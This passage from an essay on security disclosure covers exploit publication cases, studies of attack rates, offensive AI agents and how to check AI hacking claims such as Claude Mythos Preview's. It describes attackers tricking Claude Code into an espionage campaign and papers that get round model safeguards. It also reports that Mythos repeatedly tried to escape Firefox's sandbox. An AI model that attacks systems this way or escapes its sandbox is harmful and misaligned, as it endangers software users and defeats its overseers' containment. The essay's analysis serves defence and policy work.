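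Four days later, Litchfield (2003) wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The memory addresses matched, and so did a jump instruction and eight filler instructions in the same place. He estimated that this had saved the author about 20 minutes, because the rest of the worm showed that its author could have written the exploit without help. He was undecided about publishing such code in future. A week later, Leyden (2003) reported in The Register that Litchfield had concluded that publishing it did more good than harm.

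The 20-minute estimate is uncertain. Litchfield had an obvious reason to prefer a small number, although it was candid of him to publish the comparison at all. Moore and colleagues also found two mistakes in the part of the worm that picks new targets, a wrong constant and a wrong instruction. Someone who made those errors might have struggled with the overflow too, where a bad address would crash the server instead of infecting it. But the worm's author had six months after the conference, which is plenty of time for a fairly competent programmer to work from the description alone. Slammer proves that attackers reuse published code, but it is much weaker evidence that there would have been no worm without that code.

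The episode also casts doubt on the main benefit researchers claim for exploit code, that it persuades people to patch. Litchfield guesses from his penetration tests that nine out of ten SQL Servers were unpatched before Slammer and only one in ten afterwards. If he is roughly right, most administrators had not installed the available patch even after the exploit became public.

### The Exchange exploit on GitHub

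On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four zero-day flaws in Exchange, its email server, and said that a Chinese group was already exploiting them. Other groups soon began exploiting them too. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on the code-sharing site GitHub that exploited two of the flaws together. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours.

GitHub told Vice that it had removed the code because attackers were actively exploiting a recently disclosed flaw (*Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*). Jang, who had published the code, accepted the decision. He said he had wanted to give people a last chance to patch, and that the code did not work without changes. Three researchers got it working with some adjustments.

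Other specialists were angrier than Jang. Some thought Microsoft was using GitHub to shield its own product from criticism, since exploits for other companies' software stayed up. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal prevented defenders from studying the exploit while attackers kept breaking into servers. The critics were right that the worst attackers did not need Jang's exploit. According to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, at least ten advanced hacking groups had used the flaws by then, and as many as 100,000 servers were infected.

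Less skilled criminals might have needed Jang's code, and they still had many targets because an estimated 125,000 servers remained unpatched. Defenders could protect themselves without the exploit, since they had a patch and a Microsoft script that checked a server for signs of a break-in. Waiting a few weeks to publish would have done defenders little harm, so Jang's timing is hard to justify. GitHub's decision was reasonable for the same reason, but it looked bad because GitHub was judging an attack on its owner's product without a clear rule.

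GitHub then asked the public to comment on a new policy, which it adopted that June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use security research. It prohibits "direct support of unlawful attacks", such as using the site to deliver malicious programs. It also allows GitHub to restrict dual-use code in rare cases, when attackers are using the site to supply a widespread attack. On a plain reading, Jang's upload would now stay up, because nobody had shown that attackers were getting their tools from his page.

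### Copy Fail

In 2026 a similar argument broke out over a Linux flaw that the company Theori found with Xint Code, the AI vulnerability scanner it sells, and named Copy Fail. Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, suspected a weakness in how the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, handles certain data during encryption. Xint Code then checked the kernel's whole encryption section in about an hour and found the flaw, which dated from 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The exploit was a 732-byte script that ran unchanged on several versions of Linux and, by the company's account, never failed.

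UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March, that the team's fix went in on 1 April, and that Theori published on 29 April. Theori seemed to have followed the usual procedure, but it had apparently not warned distributions such as Ubuntu, Red Hat and Debian. Most people get Linux from a distribution, whose staff have to adapt each fix and send it out.

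Theori said on its website for the flaw, Copy Fail, that it had held the exploit for a month while distributions prepared, and that the major ones now had patches out. CyberScoop's *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* also says the major distributions had patched beforehand, but Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* says no fix was ready. Theori's own staff seem to have settled the question in May, when they discussed on a podcast, Wilson (2026), *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, why the exploit had come out before the distributions were ready. The website's statement was therefore misleading at best.

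Two days after publication, the US government's cyber security agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are using. CyberScoop counted hundreds of further exploits within five days, mostly AI-written copies that changed the colours or the programming language.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, the maintainer who banned the University of Minnesota from contributing to Linux, did not think it was the kernel team's job to warn the distributions. He explained on a security mailing list that the team gets flaws fixed and announces nothing to anyone (Greg KH, 2026). He said Copy Fail had not stood out among hundreds or thousands of reports until Theori published the exploit "to show off their tool". Theori could have warned the major distributions through their private list, which keeps a flaw secret for up to 14 days.

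Defenders of quick publication reply that long secrecy no longer works. The fix had been public for four weeks, so anyone who read the kernel's changes could have recognised the flaw. AI also makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw. When Copy Fail came out, one researcher saw at once that the fixes were insufficient and reported a further flaw, which another researcher independently reported nine hours later. The people who manage private reports are also overloaded. Stanley (2026), who coordinates such reports for several large open-source projects, wrote that there were too many for a process built around a 90-day limit.

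These are good reasons for shorter deadlines, but they do not justify releasing an easy exploit before most users have an update to install. Theori could have announced the flaw and a temporary workaround immediately and withheld the script for two weeks, though this would have made the launch of its flaw-finding product less dramatic.

### Whether publication increases attacks

Researchers have tried to test the claims made in these disputes. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. Symantec had recorded which programs people downloaded, including ones not yet known to be malicious, so after a flaw became public, Bilge and Dumitraş could look back for earlier files that had exploited it. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days.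 The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold.

This evidence, the most quoted against publication, is weaker than it looks. Zero-day attackers usually pick a few valuable victims, so the count starts near zero and even modest growth produces an enormous ratio. The study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. Disclosure usually comes with a patch, press coverage and sometimes an exploit, and we can't tell from the figures which of them attracted the attackers. The 312 days also matter, because victims during that time could not defend themselves against a flaw they had never heard of.

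In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots to compare flaws that were secret, public without a patch, and public with one. On average, flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks. When a patch revealed a secret flaw, attacks jumped, probably because the patch showed attackers where to look, and then faded. Patches for flaws that were already public reduced attacks. Honeypots mostly catch automated attacks, however, so the study provides little evidence about skilled intruders who target one company.

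Disclosure also has measurable benefits. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and three colleagues used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and found that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That supports Schneier's account of how companies behave, although the finding concerns disclosure in general, not the release of exploit code.

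*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) comes closest to testing full disclosure against a more limited kind. It uses alerts from the intrusion detection systems of hundreds of firms. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the possible targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Its effect was larger when many vulnerabilities were reported, perhaps because defenders were busy. If that pattern still holds, the large number of flaws now found by AI makes immediate publication more harmful than it was when Schneier defended it. The comparison may be skewed, however, because researchers choose how to disclose each flaw, and those who publish everything at once may work on different kinds of flaws.

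Attackers have also become much faster. In successive studies by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days for 2018–2019 to 44, then 32, and then five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 group before a patch existed. Research published after the patch could not have caused the first attacks on those 97 flaws, though it could have caused many later ones.

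### Announcing a flaw and releasing the code

Two cases in Mandiant's 2023 study show that the effect of public exploit code varies. The makers of WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for online shops, disclosed a serious flaw in March 2023, and attackers did little with it for months. The first public exploit appeared in early July, and by mid-July attackers were making 1.3 million attempts in a day. The security company Fortinet disclosed a flaw in its network equipment in June, and a public exploit followed within a week, but the first known attack came three months later. Exploit code probably matters most when the flaw is simple to exploit and many sites have it, as with WooCommerce Payments.

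In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) used the case-control method from medicine to compare flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that they had not. A public proof-of-concept exploit was a better sign of attack than a high official severity score, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was better still. This does not prove that public code causes attacks, because researchers and criminals tend to be interested in the same flaws.

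Culp's compromise of describing the flaw but omitting the method assumes that the method is hard to work out from the description. Brumley and colleagues weakened that assumption in 2008 with a program that compared the patched and unpatched versions of five Microsoft products and generated exploits automatically, often within minutes. AI has weakened it much further. In the Illinois group's 2024 study of publicly known flaws, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws when given the official descriptions and one without them. The agent could search the web, so it may have found information beyond the descriptions. In 2025, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* reported a system that turned published entries into working exploits for 51% of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

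The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so for many flaws, publishing an announcement is now nearly equivalent to publishing an exploit. This weakens the arguments both for withholding exploits and for publishing them. Withholding code now delays attackers by perhaps hours or days, where it might once have delayed them by weeks. But defenders who want an exploit for testing can also generate one, so they lose less by not receiving it. Whether users can install a fix on the day of the announcement still matters a great deal.

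### How an agent differs from an exploit

Litchfield's code worked against one product. He knew whom to warn, and Microsoft's patch protected anyone who installed it against the code. The developer of an offensive agent has no equivalent patch, because when a repair closes one route, the agent looks for another. A repair may also fail to close that one route completely. Heldt and colleagues found that after an AI defender had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%, although in some of those tests the defender had not finished its work.

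An agent can also become more dangerous after its release without any effort from its author, whereas an old exploit loses value as people patch. Heldt and colleagues ran the same software, OpenCode, with two of OpenAI's models on 209 known flaws. It exploited 161 with GPT-5.3-Codex and 201 with the newer GPT-5.5, while successful repairs rose only from 175 to 178. Two models are too few to establish a general trend, but anyone who already had OpenCode could get the stronger attacker by changing a setting.

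Sometimes the model supplies most of the danger, and withholding a specialised agent then achieves little, because attackers can use the same model with an ordinary programming tool such as OpenCode. But in the ARTEMIS study, the specialised agent did much better on a real network than the simpler CyAgent, even though the two scored almost the same on artificial puzzles with the same model. Developers can measure how much their agent adds to its model by giving the same model a plain, freely available tool and the same targets. If the results are close, publishing the agent's code does little harm. If the agent does far better, its developers have created most of the extra danger and have more reason to withhold it.

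Researchers also sometimes have a single company to warn, the one that runs the underlying model. It can refuse dangerous requests, watch for known patterns of attack and close accounts. Happe and Cito therefore want researchers who get round a model's safeguards to tell its provider and allow time for a response before publishing. This would help with models that companies run on their own servers, but not with models that people have already downloaded.

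### What academic papers report

Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers is the best evidence of how researchers handle these problems. They found that 57% of the papers recognised that somebody could misuse the agent, but only 15% (eight papers) reported a concrete step to prevent this. The steps they counted were giving defenders specific advice against AI attackers, disclosing new vulnerabilities, and withholding or restricting code for security reasons. Four of the eight papers reported only withholding the code.

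Only 23% of the papers that mentioned misuse took a concrete step to limit it, compared with 4% of the rest, and the sample is too small to rule out chance. Papers that mentioned misuse were also much more likely to give general advice, such as keeping systems up to date. Of the 27 papers that released their code or attack prompts, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the 27 that did not release them. Authors may feel that they need to discuss the danger when they release something, or those who write longer papers may be more likely to do both.

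Nine papers described ways around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the provider. Only two papers noted that future models would make their agent easier to abuse.

The audit measures what authors wrote, and some may have done more than they mentioned. Many who said nothing about code may have kept it private for good reasons. When Happe and Cito made the most generous assumptions they could, treating any unexplained absence of code as a safety measure, the gap shrank to 96% recognising the danger against 70% acting on it. Most of the agents also used well-known techniques, so publishing without a specific countermeasure was not necessarily reckless.

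Most of the papers appeared before the leading security conferences tightened their rules. All six conferences in Happe and Cito's comparison can now reject a paper for neglecting ethics, but their 2026 requirements vary widely. In this table, "if relevant" also covers items a conference only encourages.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
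| Separate ethics section | yes | yes | no | if relevant | if relevant | no |
| Weighing of harms and benefits | yes | if relevant | yes | if relevant | yes | no |
| Steps to reduce harm | yes | if relevant | no | if relevant | if relevant | no |
| Discussion of misuse | if relevant | no | no | if relevant | no | no |
| Coordinated disclosure | if relevant | if relevant | no | if relevant | if relevant | no |

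USENIX Security has the strictest rules of the six venues. Authors must identify the people affected, weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and either describe safeguards or list the remaining risks. They can still comply by admitting that nothing prevents misuse. None of the six venues requires every paper to discuss misuse, and AsiaCCS and EuroS&P give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

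Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them with a well-written statement. Disclosure duties don't cover most of this work either, because an agent that repeats known attacks finds no new vulnerability to report. Conferences also reward authors for sharing code so that others can check the results, which discourages them from withholding it. Under a more useful rule, authors would explain what they are releasing, what it adds to freely available tools, and what defenders can do about it.

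### The ransomware from New York University

A research team can also release an attack tool without fully intending to. On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a freely downloadable OpenAI model to write new attack scripts on each victim's machine. The scripts could search for valuable files, copy them and encrypt them. ESET said that it had seen no real attacks and that the program looked like an unfinished project or a proof of concept, but many headlines did not make this clear.

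Within days, researchers at New York University said PromptLock was theirs. They had built it in a laboratory for *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how a language model could run an entire ransomware attack. While testing it, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal shares its files with security companies and other subscribers, which is how ESET obtained the prototype. Nothing in the files identified them as academic work. The university said the prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

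The harm was small. Analysts spent time on a criminal who did not exist, and the public briefly believed that AI ransomware was already being used in attacks. The research was useful because it estimated that a complete attack would cost about 70 cents in commercial AI use, or nothing with a free model, and suggested signs that defenders could watch for. In 2026 the JadePuffer attack showed that the researchers were right to take the threat seriously.

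The university team could still have avoided the mistake easily. It could have left a contact address in the program, as the anonymous hijacker behind the 2012 Internet Census did, and tested the program against antivirus software on its own machines. A laboratory that builds more capable agents ought to treat an upload to an outside scanning or storage service as a release and decide beforehand, as it would for any release, who will be able to obtain the file.

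### What a researcher can hold back

When a flaw affects only one company's software, the decision to publish is simpler than in any of these disputes. The flaw in Lilli existed on McKinsey's servers, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints a week before CodeWall published. CodeWall could probably have shown the exact requests its agent sent, with personal data removed, without helping anyone attack Lilli. The risk of helping attackers, which is the usual reason for withholding an exploit, is therefore a poor excuse for the lack of evidence in CodeWall's account.

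For widely used software, the strongest policy on this evidence is for researchers to give the maker a firm deadline, announce the flaw when users can install the fix, and wait longer before releasing an exploit that beginners could run. Until then, the harmless test Culp suggests can meet much of the need for an exploit by letting administrators check whether they are vulnerable. If criminals are already using the flaw, the announcement should come sooner, because users may need to disconnect a system before a patch exists.

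Agents require a different kind of restraint because there will never be a time when everyone has patched against them. Researchers can publish success rates, the kinds of flaw the agent found and the traces it leaves in a victim's records, while giving the working code only to people who apply for it. In 2024, the Illinois group withheld its prompts from the public at OpenAI's request but offered them to individuals who asked. The American biosecurity board initially recommended a similar approach for the papers on bird flu in ferrets.

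Restricting access also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and a security worker at a small hospital in a poor country will find it harder to qualify than an employee of a large American firm. Other scientists will also find it harder to check the work. These drawbacks are acceptable if an agent greatly outperforms what anyone can already download, but are otherwise hard to justify. Most of the prototypes in Happe and Cito's audit probably don't meet that standard today, but a developer should repeat the comparison whenever a much stronger model appears and before publishing an update.

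## Who can certify a capability claim without spreading the capability

A developer that withholds an attack agent also makes it hard for anyone else to check what the agent can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source projects, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Releasing the model for everyone to test would have been reckless if the claim was true, but restricting access made any exaggeration harder to expose.

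### Five claims in one

A statement such as "our AI hacks software by itself" combines several claims that need different evidence:

1. The flaw exists.
2. An attacker could exploit it.
3. The AI did the work.
4. People gave it no more help than the developer admits.
5. It succeeds at a stated rate and cost.

Readers can easily mistake evidence that a model finds real bugs for evidence that it finds bugs useful to an attacker. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, mentions that an older model had found 112 bugs in Firefox, all true positives. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, only 22 of the 112 were security-sensitive. Both statements can be correct, because a bug can be real without helping an attacker.

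A real vulnerability may also be hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for much of the internet, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. The model also found a way to write outside the permitted memory of a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but it could not build a working exploit. For flaws that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already patched, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from the older model. Those exploits ran against an imitation of one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked web page. They are good evidence of skill at writing exploits, but they would not by themselves give an attacker access to someone's computer.

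How much human help the model received depends on what counts as help. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. They say that people did nothing more in almost all cases, but people had also chosen the programs and written the software that assigned each copy of the model to a different file. The model received far less help than a novice would need, though more than "by itself" suggests.

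Costs are just as easy to misread. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and point out that the smaller one makes sense only in hindsight. A less careful company could truthfully advertise only the $50 figure.

### The thousands of zero-days

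When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders had to take nearly all of this on trust at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Carlini and colleagues would not describe them for that reason. Their main evidence for the total was that contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. They wrote that if that pattern held, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

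Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe bugs first, so those 198 reports were not a random sample. A security blogger also complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the model's 244-page system card, which describes its tests and risks, contained no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate. These were fair criticisms of the evidence in April.

The evidence is much better now. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

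- 37,966 candidates, which include every distinct crash or suspected flaw
- 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed
- 6,009 of those that the firms judged valid, or 94.2%
- 5,087 findings that Anthropic or the firms had reported to the maintainers of 680 projects
- 629 that maintainers had patched

"Thousands" was therefore about right for valid findings, but these figures do not fully confirm the original claim. They cover all of Anthropic's models, so they do not show how many flaws Mythos Preview found. The valid findings include some that were already known, and so are not zero-days, and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also hired the six firms. The 94.2% rate probably does not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic still prioritizes the findings that look most serious.

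The dashboard also compares the model's first severity rating with the firm's for 1,868 findings. The two agree exactly in 88% of cases, almost the same rate as in April. But most of these findings were of high severity, where agreement was very good. The firms rated 1,222 findings high and only 189 critical. Of the 302 findings the model rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and usually lowered the rest to high. The estimate of over a thousand critical flaws relied on the overall agreement rate, so it was probably too high.

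Anthropic recommends counting patches as a more reliable guide than counting valid findings, although patches take time. A maintainer who writes a patch has normally concluded that something was wrong, and Anthropic does not pay most maintainers to reach that conclusion. By this stricter measure, 629 findings had been confirmed as of November, about an eighth of those maintainers had received.

### What two software makers found

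Mozilla's count of 271 fixes in one Firefox release is probably the best-known confirmation of the Mythos claims. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers rate 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders had struggled to find the 271 in Mozilla's public advisories, which group bugs found by its own staff into a few large entries. The three entries for that release added up to 316 because they also included bugs Mozilla had found by other methods.

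Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix. This time it made a small sample public early so that other specialists could judge the quality, including reports of a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Mozilla chose the examples, so they do not show what a typical finding looks like, but they are far more informative than a total bug count.

The fixes are strong evidence that the flaws existed but weaker evidence that attackers could have used them, because Mozilla does not generally build exploits to find out. It rates a bug as high-severity if the bug causes certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. This policy makes sense for a company that wants to fix bugs quickly, since wrongly judging a flaw harmless could hurt users. But it means that 180 high-severity bugs are not 180 working attacks. An attacker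 usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox.

Mozilla's staff also built the system that ran the model, pointed it at particular parts of the code, removed duplicate reports and checked the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an expert team can do with Mythos Preview than of what a beginner could do with it. Mozilla was not fully independent either, because it had early access to the model through its partnership with Anthropic. But it did publish some unflattering details. The model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a method that an earlier redesign of Firefox had blocked, and Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

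The developers of curl, a program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices, were less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to the model, but the access did not arrive for weeks, and eventually somebody else ran the scan for him. As he recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were not errors, because the documentation already described the behaviour. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

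Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". His result is good evidence about curl, where other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The scan therefore tested what Mythos Preview could add after cheaper tools had been used, which many buyers would want to know. But it was one scan of one unusually well-checked program, and Stenberg accepts that the model may do much better elsewhere.

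A software maker knows its own code better than any outside judge and has to see the flaw anyway to fix it, so asking it to confirm the report discloses nothing extra. But confirming reports takes time. Stenberg wrote in May that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025, and that he was spending almost all his working hours on them. An AI developer that wants maintainers to certify thousands of findings is asking for a lot of work, often from volunteers, and ought to pay for some of it.

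### The British range test

The UK's AISI tested a different part of the claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten runs of the model on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

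AISI ran the test itself and counted the failures, so it could judge how often the model succeeded and how much help it had. Ten attempts are still very few. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

The result also applied to only one version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which imitates industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed the second range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of the model and, like a review board's approval, lapse when the developer changes the model.

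AISI tested Mythos Preview on an artificial network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, described the result accurately but more dramatically at a conference in London: "It was a system that hacked" (Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*).

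The range test did not cover the zero-day claim, and the Firefox fixes did not show whether the model could attack a company on its own. Neither showed that Mythos Preview could find a new flaw and use it to get through a well-defended network, but people who cite the two together can easily give the impression that somebody has confirmed this.

### The small-model objection

The most widely cited technical objection came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight other models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used as a showcase, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out the main steps of the OpenBSD flaw.

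The article *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AISLE had told the small models which code to examine and what kind of problem to look for. This is a good reply because most of the difficulty lies in finding the few relevant lines among hundreds of thousands, and a model that can recognize a flaw when shown the code could not necessarily have found it. AISLE has also said it does not claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits autonomously.

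AISLE's experiment still supports the narrower point that if a cheap model can recognise a flaw in a short piece of code, somebody could write software that feeds it a whole program piece by piece. That might work, or it might produce too many false alarms to sort through. A fair comparison would give each model the same complete programs and budget, include code with no known flaws, and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

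In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport says that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent can check them. This was too strong for April, since Anthropic had described a few patched flaws in enough detail for specialists to examine. But he was right that the company's description of the flaws it kept secret should have carried little weight by itself.

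### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints five months earlier. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that the company called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group had tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic said that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work.

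Many security specialists thought the report contained too little evidence. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The report gave no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can check their own systems for. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article published by the University of Melbourne, notes that good incident reports usually include them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf".

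Indicators of compromise would have helped defenders and might have let victims confirm that the attacks took place, but they would have done little to prove that an AI was responsible. If the attackers used ordinary tools, the traces would be much the same whether a person or a model issued the commands. Very fast activity would be a clue, but conventional scripts are fast too.

The 80 to 90% figure is even harder to check because it could refer to the share of commands, working hours or decisions. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that other researchers doubted it. A person who chooses the victim and approves the theft of its data might issue 1% of the commands and still be in charge. Anthropic's own report has a section on autonomous operations "with human supervision", so Anthropic did not mean that the AI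 acted alone.

Only Anthropic had the conversations between the attackers and the model, which were the best evidence of who did what. It had good reasons not to publish them, since they could have identified victims and taught other criminals how to trick the model. But it could have let an independent investigator read them, as OpenAI later did with METR after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigator could have reported how often a person intervened, and when, without printing the prompts.

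The Mythos claims were eventually easier to check than claims about an espionage campaign, because each flaw remained in the software until a maintainer looked at it. A campaign is already over by the time the developer announces it, and unless someone independent sees the records soon afterwards, the public may never be able to confirm the developer's account.

### Six possible certifiers

No certifier has everything needed to check a capability claim. The best choice depends on which part of the claim is in doubt and how much dangerous material the certifier would have to handle.

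| Certifier | Independence | Skill | Access | Safe handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | very low | high | everything, including failed runs | good, since nothing has to leave the company |
| Affected software maker | mixed | best for its own code | the report and its own source code | good, since it needs the details to make a fix |
| Government institute | fairly high | high, but few staff | unreleased models, if the developer agrees | usually good |
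| Paid evaluator | limited by its contract | high | whatever the client allows | varies |
| Academic reviewers | fairly high | varies | mostly public models and papers | often weaker |
| Contest or bounty judges | high for the set task | high for the set task | the entry, rarely the agent's full records | good when the targets are artificial or the owner receives the report |

A software maker may play down a flaw to protect its reputation, or welcome a large number of fixes because they make it look diligent. Stenberg, who has worked on curl for almost thirty years, writes that he cannot help taking criticism of it personally. His judgement may still be right, but a second opinion is useful when a maker rejects most of a report.

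Government institutes have a less obvious conflict of interest. Governments also break into foreign computers, and an agency that learns about an unpatched flaw may prefer to keep it secret, as the US National Security Agency did with the flaw later used in WannaCry. AISI is not an intelligence agency, although Adam Beaumont joined it from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service. A government institute can avoid most of this problem by testing models only on artificial targets and leaving undisclosed flaws to the software makers.

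Academics usually have less commercial interest in a capability claim, but they often have to work with what companies make public. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, keep a public scoreboard of AI systems' part in finding zero-days. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE notes that the scoreboard ranks his company first in three of eight categories. He also acknowledges that his comparison covers only the public record and leaves out discoveries that companies have not yet disclosed. A system can lead such a ranking because its owner discloses quickly or runs it more often.

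A respected institution may also repeat a developer's figure without checking it. flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos* accuses the US National Academies of doing this in a June 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity, which included Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on a test called CyberGym. The blog goes too far in calling the score proven false, since AISLE's experiment tested something else. But if the figure came from Anthropic, as the blog says, including it in an official report did not verify it.

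Evaluators can often test an agent without receiving a copy of it. The developer can run the agent on its own computers and let the evaluator send it tasks. The evaluator keeps the targets secret until the test begins, so the developer cannot prepare the agent for them, and both sides record every action. A thief who broke into the evaluator's office could steal the results and the test targets, but not the agent. The evaluator must trust that the developer is running the agent it claims to be running.

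### Proving possession with a hash

A developer can also commit itself to a claim now and let everyone check it later. To do this, it uses a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The string works like a fingerprint, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. The procedure is as follows:

1. The finder writes a full report on the flaw and saves the file.
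2. The finder puts the file through the hash function and gets the fingerprint.
3. The finder publishes the fingerprint but keeps the report secret.
4. The finder sends the report privately to the software maker and waits for a fix.
5. After the fix, the finder publishes the original report.
6. Anyone can put the report through the same function and compare the result with the fingerprint from step 3.

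If the two match, the finder must have had exactly this report when the fingerprint appeared. The method relies on a good hash function, so that nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the report or construct two different reports with the same fingerprint. If the report is very short, an attacker could still recover it by guessing likely texts and trying each one, but the finder can prevent this by adding random characters to the file.

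Anthropic used this method for the Mythos findings. At the end of its April account, it published 15 fingerprints of reports and exploits, including those of two web browser attacks and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the product's maker. A copy of the page from 17 July still showed 15 fingerprints and no documents. This did not break the promise, because even a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would not have been due for publication until 20 August.

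Anthropic has since used the method on a much larger scale, and by November its dashboard listed 7,349 fingerprints. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the disclosure period for a flaw has ended, readers can download the original document and check it as in step 6. The public entries include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use. Readers cannot look up the original 15 fingerprints on the dashboard because it uses longer ones than the April account did.

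Anthropic pointed out in April that a fingerprint does not show what a file contains, and that the file "could be empty". A list of 7,349 fingerprints is therefore not evidence of 7,349 flaws until Anthropic discloses the files and somebody reproduces the results. The dates on the dashboard also come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day a fingerprint first appeared, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the page to prove the date.

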